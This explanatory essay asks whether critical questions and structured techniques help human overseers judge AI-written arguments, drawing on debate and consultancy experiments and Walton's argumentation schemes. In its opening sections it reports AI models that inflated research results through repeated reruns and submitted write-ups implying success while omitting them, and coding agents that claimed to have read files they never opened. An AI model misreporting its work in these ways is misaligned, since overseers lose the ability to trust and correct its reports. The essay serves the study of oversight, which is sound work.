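# Can structured questioning keep people from judging AI arguments by intuition?

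## Why people judge arguments by intuition, and what a remedy would have to show

An overseer is a person who judges an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output in order to train the system, approve the output or act on it. Overseers often have to accept or reject arguments that they cannot fully check. For example, an overseer may have one afternoon to read forty pages of analysis. Overseers in that position are tempted to use heuristic judgment, which means accepting or rejecting an argument by a quick cue, such as its length, its confident tone or the reputation of its source, without examining its reasons.

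Two older traditions, neither developed with AI in mind, offer procedures that might help. Argumentation theorists, who study how people reason in ordinary disputes, have drawn up critical questions, each meant to check for one typical way a common type of argument fails. Intelligence agencies teach their analysts structured analytic techniques, written step-by-step procedures meant to make reasoning explicit and less biased. Whether either can help an overseer depends on what goes wrong when people read AI arguments and on what counts as help.

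### A report that left out the deciding fact

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two AI models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new method of post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run. Each model received 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Epoch compared their methods with a recent technique by human researchers that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after Epoch excluded the illegitimate part of Sol's result and allowed for slower training. Both models still submitted write-ups implying that they had succeeded.

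The inflation came from reruns. Scores in this kind of training vary randomly between runs, so anyone who trains a useless method several times and keeps the best score will appear to have found something. If the variation follows a normal curve, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. Both models reran near-identical training in this way, and their transcripts contain acknowledgements that doing so would falsely raise the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, for some of the metrics, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion or incoherence.

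An overseer who reads such a write-up sees a familiar argument: the model changed the training method and the scores went up, so the new method works. This argument is defeasible, meaning that it gives good but not conclusive support and that new information can overturn it. Here that information was the number of runs, which Sol's write-up did not include. A careful reader could at most have become suspicious and asked to see the logs.

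Omissions of this kind are common. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 AI agents to review collections of code or documents and compared the agents' final reports with records of what they had done. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent had not opened some of the files. In about four out of five of those runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Runs with false claims of coverage missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which the agent had opened every file. Full research papers written by AI agents have similar problems. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents write follow-up papers to 15 pieces of published science, and *Beyond fabrication* (2026) gives the results for 135 such papers. Only 21 passed the check on research integrity, which covers,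 for example, whether reported values trace back to recorded outputs. None of the 21 also passed the further checks on completeness and scientific quality. An AI model graded the papers using criteria that scientists had verified, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

### What machine checking settles

Overseers can judge formal proofs largely without relying on impressions. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking.

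In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI system Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read, but it was written in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Within a day, Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors and that a separately written checking program had accepted the entire proof in under half an hour. The people who build and use Lean and its shared mathematics library certified the result in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of the checkers they used have themselves been mathematically proved, assuming standard set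 theory, never to accept an invalid proof. The checking never depended on how persuasive the proof looked or who had produced it.

People still have one job here, confirming that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives an example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A programmer who writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers" has made a false statement, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert spots this at a glance, but other statements are harder to check. The classification of finite simple groups, a recently formalised theorem, has a statement that rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.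 Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main result.

Even so, the human part of the job has shrunk from 17 million lines to one statement. The work of checking Fable 5's write-up can't be reduced in a similar way. No further fact can undo the conclusion of a valid proof, but one further fact, the number of reruns, undid the conclusion about the training method. No finite set of rules lists every fact that could undo such a conclusion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Proving a theorem is crisp, but deciding what a set of experiments implies is fuzzy, and so are most of the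 questions an overseer will want an AI research report to answer.

### Quick cues and careful reading

Psychologists began to study how people handle arguments they cannot or will not examine long before AI systems could produce them. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had students read a persuasive message from a likable or an unlikable communicator, who gave either two arguments or six. Some students had a reason to care about the topic because they expected to discuss it at a later session; the others expected to discuss something else. Among those who expected to discuss the topic, six arguments changed opinions more than two did, and the communicator's likability made no difference. The other students were swayed by likability but not by the number of arguments.

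Chaiken calls effortful reading systematic processing and quick reading heuristic processing. People must be both willing and able to process systematically, which takes time and knowledge. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model similarly distinguishes a central route to persuasion, through careful thought about the arguments, from a peripheral route, through cues unrelated to their merits. *Central and Peripheral Routes*, a paper on the model, notes how much the two accounts have in common. Macmillan's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* gives a textbook example of a peripheral shortcut, assuming that someone who speaks for a long time must have a valid point, and long AI reports encourage the same assumption.

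Overseers may judge arguments by intuition even when they take their work seriously, as a later experiment by Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran suggests. *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994) varied the importance of the task, the credibility of the source, and whether the arguments were strong, weak or ambiguous. When the task mattered little, people's opinions depended on the source's credibility alone. When it mattered a good deal and the arguments were clear, people went by the arguments, at least where these contradicted the impression given by the source. But when the arguments were ambiguous, credibility swayed even the people who were trying hard, partly by biasing how they interpreted the content. A motivated overseer reading an ambiguous research report is in this last position.

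These experiments measured changes in attitude, mostly on questions without a correct answer. So they show which features of a message persuade people, but provide little evidence of how often those features lead people to wrong conclusions.

Not everyone accepts the division into two routes, either. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argue that people do the same thing in both cases, namely reason from evidence to a conclusion. "An expert wrote this, and experts are usually right" is on their view a short argument in its own right, and people can examine it as they would any other. The dispute has a practical side. If there are two modes of thought, a remedy has to push people from one into the other. If there is only one, it is enough to supply a missing premise or to get people to question a premise they took for granted, which is closer to what critical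 questions do. (The philosopher Douglas Walton, who did much to develop those questions, explains many fallacies as shortcuts of this kind.)

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that shortcuts which ignore most of the available information can do as well as elaborate analysis, and sometimes better, particularly when information is scarce and the future uncertain. But the shortcut has to suit its environment. Trusting the more experienced of two doctors, for example, is a good rule wherever experience goes with skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, notes in its research agenda *Cognitive Science* that non-experts can often tell which experts to trust from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness. It lists as an open question whether similar signals exist for AI models.

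The way AI models are trained gives reason to doubt that confidence and polish indicate a correct argument. Developers train the models partly on human approval, which rewards whatever wins approval, whether or not it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the surviving errors will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Confidence and polish may once have accompanied competence because they were hard to fake, but a language model can produce both easily. Gigerenzer's condition for relying on such cues then fails, although the rule has served people well elsewhere.

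### The limits of human supervision

AISI has given the fullest statement of the wider problem. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, start from the fact that human judgments enter at every stage of making an AI system behave as people want, from the choice of training data to the auditing of the finished system. They name five bottlenecks:

- biased and context-sensitive judgment
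- plural and contested values
- limited attention and throughput
- limited counterfactual reasoning, that is, reasoning about what would have happened otherwise
- verification that the supervisor's own expertise limits

Procedures for questioning an argument apply mainly to the first and the last of these, and they could easily make the third worse, since every question takes time. In a workshop proposal, the same lead researchers add that known biases in human choice also distort the feedback developers use for training. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, mention anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it, and satisficing, in which people stop searching at the first acceptable option.

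Bowkis and colleagues, most of them also at AISI, add a difficulty with bodies of evidence. Suppose an AI system writes ten papers, each supporting the claim that its successor is safe. Together they make a strong case if they are independent, but they are worth little more than one paper if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption. An overseer who checks them one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

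Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge unaided. AISI describes the usual idea as reducing a hard judgment to easier ones that people can make reliably. The best-known proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that each system has an incentive to expose the other's errors, which does some of the judge's work, and that the method assumes it is easier to argue for the truth than for a falsehood. Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Consultancy is closer to the ordinary situation of an overseer, who is alone with one report and one author. Researchers have tested both methods with human judges, and the results are evidence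 of how well people manage without a set procedure.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that ways of improving human judgment, such as structured deliberation and adversarial review, are likely to be insufficient because human judgment is fundamentally limited. They report no experiment that tests this. Their argument also concerns the hardest case, supervising systems well beyond human ability, and a procedure that falls short there could still help someone reading a report like Sol's.

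### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A questioning procedure can be "effective" in several ways. People who use it may raise more objections. They may show less bias, for instance by giving less weight to who wrote a report. Their judgments may become more consistent, so that two overseers reach the same verdict on the same report, or one overseer reaches it twice. Or their verdicts may be correct more often. An overseer needs correct verdicts, but the other three effects are easier to measure, and it is natural to assume that correct verdicts accompany them.

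Raising more objections does not necessarily lead to more correct verdicts. For example, an overseer might have to judge ten AI reports, five sound and five flawed. Without a procedure, the overseer raises about one objection per report and accepts all five sound reports and three flawed ones, so seven verdicts are correct. The overseer then works conscientiously through a list of critical questions and raises four objections per report. Most of them are reasonable, since almost any piece of research has a smallish sample or an untested assumption, but they apply to sound and flawed reports alike. Alarmed by these objections, the overseer rejects all five flawed reports and three sound ones, so seven verdicts are still correct.

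| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Objections per report | 1 | 4 |
| Sound reports accepted | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Flawed reports rejected | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Correct verdicts | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The questions have made this overseer more suspicious without making them better at telling good reports from bad. An experimenter who counted only objections would record a fourfold improvement, and one who tested only flawed reports would see a rise from two correct verdicts to five. For that reason a fair test has to include sound arguments too. (If accepting a flawed report does far more damage than rejecting a sound one, the extra suspicion may be worth having. But an overseer could get it more cheaply by simply deciding to reject more.)

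Overseers can also become less biased or more consistent without becoming more accurate. Two overseers who reject every report agree perfectly, but each is right about half of these ten reports. And if one developer's models do write sounder reports than another's, an overseer who learns to ignore the developer's name loses a useful cue, and will judge less accurately unless examining the content makes up for it.

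Correctness is the hardest of the four to measure, because somebody has to know the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that an expert in the field can judge easily but a layperson cannot, or finished research whose results are not in the AI model's training data. An experimenter could randomly assign people to two groups, give both the same AI arguments, have only one group use the procedure, and count the correct verdicts in each. The group without the procedure should spend as long reading, because any gain might otherwise come from the extra time alone.

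## How well people judge AI arguments without a set procedure

A questioning procedure needs to help people judge AI arguments more accurately than they do without one. Experiments on debate and consultancy give some idea of that unaided accuracy, because the experimenters know the right answers and ask each judge for a verdict before and after the AI systems argue.

In the early experiments, the results depended largely on what the debaters could see. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't help people answer questions about long texts. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues showed the source text to the debaters but hid it from the judges, and debate beat consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues used a similar arrangement with AI debaters in 2024, and debate again helped human judges. Unlike the judges in these two later studies, an overseer can usually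 read the whole report but lacks the expertise to judge it.

### Debate and consultancy on unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people in this position. They recruited about 690 people online and kept the answers of 507 after exclusions. Their five experiments covered ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople follow closely, such as exascale computing and lab-grown embryo models. Each judge first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound, or that they have not. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with the wrong belief.

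The judges then chose between two narrower statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. On supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government only funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Claude Opus 4.5, instructed never to concede, then argued the matter over three rounds of at most 100 words per turn, and the judges chose again. They had agreed not to look anything up.

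Debate raised the share of correct verdicts from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy moved it from 51.3% to 48.8%. Of the 92 people who judged a debate, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four did the reverse. Of the 80 in consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, so the consultant changed many people's minds without improving overall accuracy. Average confidence nevertheless rose more in consultancy, from 57 to 73, than in debate, where it rose from 58 to 68.

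With two options, people who guess are right half the time, so 57.6% is a modest score. Judges would score about the same if 15 in 100 knew the answer and the other 85 guessed. The margin of error for 92 judges is about ten percentage points either way, so the final score alone can't rule out guessing. The gain is also large partly because the judges started at 41%, below chance, and random guessing would have raised their score to about 50%. Still, their changes of mind don't look random. Of the 23 switches, 19 were corrections, compared with the 13 or 14 expected if judges had switched without regard to the truth.

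Judges who began with the wrong general belief improved most, from 20% to 44% accuracy, which was still worse than chance. Those who began with the right belief went from 62% to 70%. Neither change is statistically significant by itself.

The comparison between debate and consultancy is less certain than it looks from the headline figures. Carro and colleagues report significance tests that compare each group with its own starting point, and chance could produce a gap like that between 57.6% and 48.8% in groups this small. The consultancy group also started ten points higher, which left it less room to improve. Among judges with the right general belief, the two groups started almost level, and debate ended at 70% and consultancy at 58%, so debate's advantage doesn't seem to come only from the different starting points. But each of these smaller groups had fewer than 50 people.

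The questions were also simpler than most of those an overseer has to decide, since their difficulty came from obscure facts rather than long reasoning. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

### What free questioning added

Consultancy is more relevant to structured questioning than debate is, because consultancy judges could question the AI, while debate judges only read. Carro and colleagues describe the judge and consultant taking turns, with the judge asking questions to try to draw out the right answer. Nobody gave the judges a list of questions or a method for choosing them, so the condition was in effect a small test of unstructured questioning. The judges were no more accurate afterward than before.

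There are at least two explanations. The judges may have asked poor questions, or they may have asked good ones and received misleading answers. The researchers don't report what people asked. But the system that answered was also trying to win, so a judge who asked for more support for a false claim would get it. An overseer who questions an AI system about its own report faces the same problem whenever the system is concealing something or is mistaken.

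The experiment can't show whether the questions helped, because every group that heard a consultant could reply. In an earlier experiment on a different subject, judges could ask questions in both formats.

### Judges with strong opinions

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19 because many people have firm views on it. They selected 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half held mainstream scientific views and half were sceptical of them. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121, whose answers experts had established from journal articles. A correct general view doesn't settle such claims. For example, someone who believes that masks work may still not know whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones.

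The experiment had 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, each with three rounds. GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants and could cite reference sources. Each consultant argued for a randomly chosen side.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy changed little with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges could ask questions in both formats, so the chance to ask questions can't alone explain the gain from debate. Debate also included an opponent with a reason to attack the other side's case.

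Rahman and colleagues emphasise that judges with mainstream views finished 15.2 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. About half of that gap arose because consultancy made these judges worse, lowering their scores from 63.4% to 55.9%, while debate raised them from 64.2% to 71.1%. Sceptical judges improved in both formats, by seven points with debate and five with consultancy, and the 4.7-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

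The consultant was wrong about half the time, and people could tell its sound cases from its unsound ones only to some extent. Their verdicts agreed with it 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. Half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up after a consultant argued against it.

The judges' confidence was also a poor guide to what was true. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person states and what turns out to be true. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate judges did slightly better than that, at 0.231, and consultancy judges did clearly worse, at 0.335.

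All 896 sessions came from the same 68 people, who had lived through the pandemic, so the results may not carry over to subjects that people know less about. But the main result matches that of Carro and colleagues, who also found that hearing a single advocate and questioning it freely did not make people more accurate.

### When the AI is usually right

Most overseers deal with systems that they know are usually right, unlike an experimental consultant that argues for a random side. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but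 not all of the time" (the true figure was 75%), and revised their estimate. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI and gave a last estimate.

Participants did research that was supposed to let them check the AI's answer, but afterwards they were more confident in that answer, including when it was wrong. One participant, who had found nothing that disputed the AI, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. People weren't entirely credulous, since they moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. Confidence in wrong answers rose even among later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer.

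Everyone in this study committed to a view before seeing the AI's answer, but this safeguard didn't stop their confidence in wrong answers from rising. It may still have helped a little, but we can't tell from this study because no group saw the answer first. The early estimates were also not much better than guesses. Someone who thinks an option is 52% likely has hardly any view to defend, and an overseer who knows the field well might hold on to a first judgement more firmly.

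Half of the participants also received six questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The questions didn't improve accuracy, as 73% of verdicts were correct with them and 74% without. Among the first 67 participants, those with the questions did slightly worse. For the 12 items that the AI had answered wrongly, experts judged that only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. Better questions might have helped, but even a good question takes time that people could have spent pursuing their own.

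*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer account of the project, reports on ten people who did the same research without seeing an AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as the other participants, and the best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study. The scores show how much individuals differ, but ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held others back.

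The longer account also describes an experiment in which 192 people questioned an older model, GPT-3.5, as they liked, for about seven minutes per question. They had some tips, such as asking for specific facts first and putting each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored higher by copying the model's own answers, which were 75% accurate.

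The transcripts show why. Each of the 192 people faced one question that the model had got wrong when the researchers asked it directly, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer. In 20 of these 72 cases, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies, so free questioning does sometimes expose an error. But the overall score implies that people also missed the right answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model's first guess was correct, which outweighed the 72 gains. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would also be of little use against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

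Half of the 192 participants first read a short argument for each option. They did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong, but not significantly better overall.

Without asking any questions, an overseer can always stick with their first impression or accept whatever the AI says. The table compares these two policies with what people achieved when they questioned a single AI system or researched its answer.

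| | Correct at first | Correct if they had always accepted the AI's answer | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51% | about 50% | 49% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61% | 49% | 60% |
| Recchia and colleagues, free questioning | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues, online research | slightly over 50% | 75% | 74% |

People did not do better than both policies in any of these experiments. A procedure that only helped them match the better policy would have added nothing for an overseer who knew which policy was better, because the overseer could have just followed that policy.

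Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2022: people who talked to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues later examined the transcripts and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and those who sent none did best. Hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more errors, so the conversations needn't have caused the errors. Many participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, but it doesn't involve judging arguments. On the other task, which tested reading comprehension, the length of the conversation made no difference.

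### Several judges instead of one

If single judges do poorly, an organisation could ask several and count votes. Carro and colleagues simulated this after their experiment by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority in these groups was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident votes, the figures rose to 45.8% and 65.3%. The second figure is the highest score that human judges reached in the study.

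Much of the benefit of voting comes from arithmetic rather than better individual judgment. If three people each have a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 65% of the time. The same arithmetic lowers accuracy when people tend to be wrong. Groups in which most members started with the wrong general belief reached only 42% accuracy, or 44% with weighted votes. Voting would therefore do little to help overseers who share a misconception.

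Discussion didn't make judges more accurate either. After some judges talked the debate over in a chat room for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Earlier, right after reading a debate, judges' confidence was somewhat related to their accuracy. Those who were at least 75% sure were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

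Overseers also cannot rely on weaker AI models to judge debates for them. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Most of the other models showed no clear change.

### Shortcuts and missing knowledge

People misjudged arguments in these experiments for at least two reasons, which need different remedies. Some had the knowledge and skill to see that an argument was weak but relied on a quick cue instead. Others examined the argument but couldn't tell it was weak because they lacked a fact or a skill.

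Shortcuts clearly play a part. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that presentation moved the verdicts of 369 judges by 8.6 percentage points, although the evidence was the same. The participant who concluded that the AI's answer was correct after finding nothing against it also took a shortcut. That inference is only as good as the search behind it, and 20 minutes of reading about an unfamiliar branch of law may well miss the decisive rule. Someone who had asked "would I have found the problem if there was one?" might at least have been less sure.

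The debate about supersonic flight shows how missing knowledge can make an argument hard to judge. One debater pointed out that Concorde, a supersonic passenger jet, began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The reply is logical, but it assumes that there were no such aircraft. Anyone who remembers Concorde can reject it at once, but someone who has never heard of Concorde must choose between two confident, contradictory claims, and reading them more carefully won't help much.

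Deferring to the AI is sometimes reasonable in that position. A participant who had struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Because the model is right three times in four, this was sensible. Recchia and colleagues attribute their results to both confirmation bias and the specialised subjects, but their data don't show how much each contributed.

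Questioning may help only with shortcuts. A question can send readers back to a premise they passed over, but if they have no way to find out whether it is true, they can at most lower their confidence. (That would have helped the consultancy judges, who became much surer without becoming more accurate.) Debate may help with both kinds of error, because an opponent can point out a flaw the judge overlooked or mention a fact the judge never knew. The gains from debate therefore don't show which kind of error the judges had been making. An experimenter could find out by giving some judges the missing facts and others only a prompt to look at the argument again. If only the facts improved their verdicts, a list of questions would have helped them little.

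## How critical questions test an argument

Argumentation theorists sort everyday arguments into argumentation schemes, which are common patterns that support their conclusions only provisionally, and attach critical questions to the schemes. These questions are more specific than advice to look at an argument again, which leaves readers to work out what to look for.

Arthur Hastings introduced critical questions in 1963. The standard collection is *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), by Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, counts 60 main schemes and 44 variants in the book. Some have as many as seven questions, and 49 have none.

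### From scheme to verdict

An overseer who uses the method identifies the scheme behind an argument, asks the questions that belong to it, obtains answers and revises the verdict. In the 2008 collection, argument from expert opinion has two premises and a conclusion:

- Major premise: source E is an expert in a field that includes the claim A.
- Minor premise: E asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: A is true.

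This scheme has six critical questions, illustrated here with an invented example. A company is considering putting solar panels on a warehouse, and its AI system writes: "The roof can carry the panels without reinforcement. The structural engineer Ines Moreau has confirmed that steel-framed warehouses can bear the extra weight." Moreau is the source E, and the claim about this roof is A. The overseer looks up the interview that the system cites and some background on Moreau.

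| Critical question | What the overseer finds |
|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is Moreau as an expert? | She has practised for twenty years and publishes regularly. |
| Field: is she an expert in the field that the claim belongs to? | Yes, she specialises in industrial roofs. |
| Opinion: what did she assert that implies the claim? | She said that most steel-framed warehouses dating from after 1990 can bear the weight. This one dates from 1974. |
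| Trustworthiness: is she personally reliable? | A company that installs solar panels pays her as an adviser. |
| Consistency: does the claim fit with what other experts assert? | Two other engineers recommend inspecting any roof from before 1990. |
| Backup evidence: does her assertion rest on evidence? | Yes, on a survey of 200 roofs, all of them newer than this one. |

A reader who judged the argument by Moreau's credentials would have accepted it, since the expertise and field questions reveal no problems. The argument fails on the opinion question because Moreau said nothing about buildings as old as this one, and her survey doesn't cover them either. The payments are a reason to be careful with her statements, but the argument would fail even if she were entirely honest.

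*Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* (Godden and Walton, 2007) discusses two ways in which new information can defeat an argument. The information can undermine the step from the premises to the conclusion, or it can override the argument by supporting the opposite conclusion. The date of the warehouse undermines the AI system's argument, but it doesn't show that the roof is too weak. An inspection that found the beams too thin would override the argument. So the overseer should stop treating the claim as supported and send someone to inspect the roof, without concluding that the panels can't be installed.

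Before looking up the interview, the overseer also had to rely on the AI system's word for what Moreau had said. That step is itself an argument, and it fits a scheme called argument from position to know. Its critical questions are whether the source is in a position to know, whether it is honest, and whether it made the assertion. Here the overseer should ask whether the system had opened the interview. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested often claimed to have read files they had never opened.

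Identifying the scheme takes judgment, because people rarely write out all their premises. The philosopher Robert Pinto objects that readers can recognise a scheme only after they have filled in the missing premises, so the scheme can't have helped them do it. Godden and Walton accept part of this objection. They treat the choice of scheme as a hypothesis. The reader picks a scheme that fits the wording and context, uses it to work out what else an argument of that kind needs, and checks whether the text supports that reading.

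The choice of scheme affects which weaknesses an overseer finds. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up implied that its new training method worked. An overseer could treat this as the opinion of an expert system and would ask about the system's credentials. But the write-up also fits argument from sign, in which an observable fact indicates something else, as bear tracks in the snow indicate a bear. Blair (1998), in *Walton’s Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning*, quotes two critical questions for this scheme: how strongly the sign correlates with the thing it indicates, and whether other events would account for it more reliably. An overseer who asked what else could produce higher scores would soon think of luck and repeated runs, which had inflated Sol's results.

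An argument can also fit both a narrow scheme and a broader one. In Blair's example, June tells someone with an aching knee to take ibuprofen because the doctor prescribed it. She could be relying on a scheme about doctors and treatments, or on a broader one about authorities and problems. The medical scheme might include a question about side effects that the broader one lacks. Blair notes that Walton gives no rule for choosing between the two schemes.

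Critical questions also differ in how much they add to ordinary care. Verheij (2002), in *Dialectical Argumentation with Argumentation Schemes*, distinguishes four roles. Some questions challenge a premise, and some point to other arguments for or against the conclusion. Readers can do both with any argument, so they hardly need a scheme to prompt them. Other questions point to exceptions, such as an expert's mistake, or to conditions that must hold before the scheme can be used. Most of the specialised knowledge is in these last two kinds. By Lumer's tally, almost half of the questions in the 2008 collection ask whether a premise is true or justified, although many of them point to the particular way that premise tends to be false. Nearly two in five concern facts that would keep true premises from supporting the conclusion.

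### How shortcuts skip the conditions

Walton's theory of fallacies gives a reason to expect critical questions to counter heuristic judgment. Logic textbooks have long described a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it is, but this description doesn't explain why it seems better. In *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are*, Walton (2010) proposes that many fallacies have the structure of a shortcut that people use every day. For expert opinion, the shortcut is "an expert says A, so A".

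The full argument also needs a general premise that what experts assert is generally true. It assumes that the expert works in the relevant field, that the claim falls within that field, that the expert is credible and that the assertion rests on evidence. It fails if the expert turns out to be untrustworthy or to contradict other experts. Someone who takes the shortcut goes straight from "E is an expert" and "E says A" to the conclusion. Both of those premises may be true, so a reader who checks only them will miss a mistake in a condition that nobody considered.

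Walton thinks people jump to the conclusion out of habit, because similar jumps have served them well, not because they have the full scheme in mind and confuse it with the shortcut. The habit is often sound. Walton cites a rule for sorting heart-attack patients, which classes a patient as high-risk if systolic blood pressure is below 91. Of the remaining patients, those under 62.5 years old are low-risk, and for older ones the doctor only needs to check whether the heart is beating faster than 100 times a minute. Gigerenzer's group reported that this rule was more accurate than some complex statistical methods.

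The same analysis applies to arguments from a lack of evidence. The shortcut "I found nothing against A, so A is true" skips the premise that if A were false, I would have found out. With that premise, the argument can be reasonable. Historians have found no record of Roman soldiers receiving medals after their deaths. If they have searched the surviving records thoroughly, they can provisionally conclude that Rome gave no such medals. Walton's critical questions for this scheme are how deep the search went and how deep it needed to go. Both apply to the participant in Recchia and colleagues' study who accepted the AI's answer after finding nothing against it.

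In a worse kind of fallacy, the person making the argument refuses to let anyone question it. Walton's example is someone who cites a medical expert and answers every doubt with "Are you a doctor?" The doubter may not be a doctor, but the arguer treats expert opinion as if it could never be wrong.

If heuristic judgment means skipping conditions, a list of those conditions should help by reminding the reader of them. This theoretical case for critical questions depends on an account of heuristic judgment that Walton calls a hypothesis and supports with examples, not experiments. The theory also doesn't cover every error. Walton lists twelve major fallacies that schemes can help to analyse, but others, such as begging the question and equivocation (using a word in two senses), don't fit any particular scheme. An overseer could work through the questions for expert opinion without noticing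 that an AI report had changed the meaning of "safe" halfway through.

The theory also only deals with what the reader pays attention to. An overseer who asks whether Moreau's statement applies to a building from 1974 still has to find the interview and understand it.

### Who has to supply the evidence

The burden of proof is the obligation to support a claim or give it up. Theorists at first held that any appropriate critical question shifted this burden back to the person who had made the argument. Walton later divided the questions into two groups. A question about expertise, field, opinion or backup evidence defeats the argument until the arguer gives a suitable answer, because the arguer vouched for these things by citing an expert. A question about trustworthiness or consistency has this effect only once the questioner produces some evidence of bias or dishonesty, or of what other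 experts say.

Without this division, anyone could defeat any expert testimony just by asking "But is she honest?" In the warehouse example, if the overseer asks what Moreau said, the AI system has to produce the interview. A question about her honesty doesn't count against her testimony until the overseer learns of the payments from the installer.

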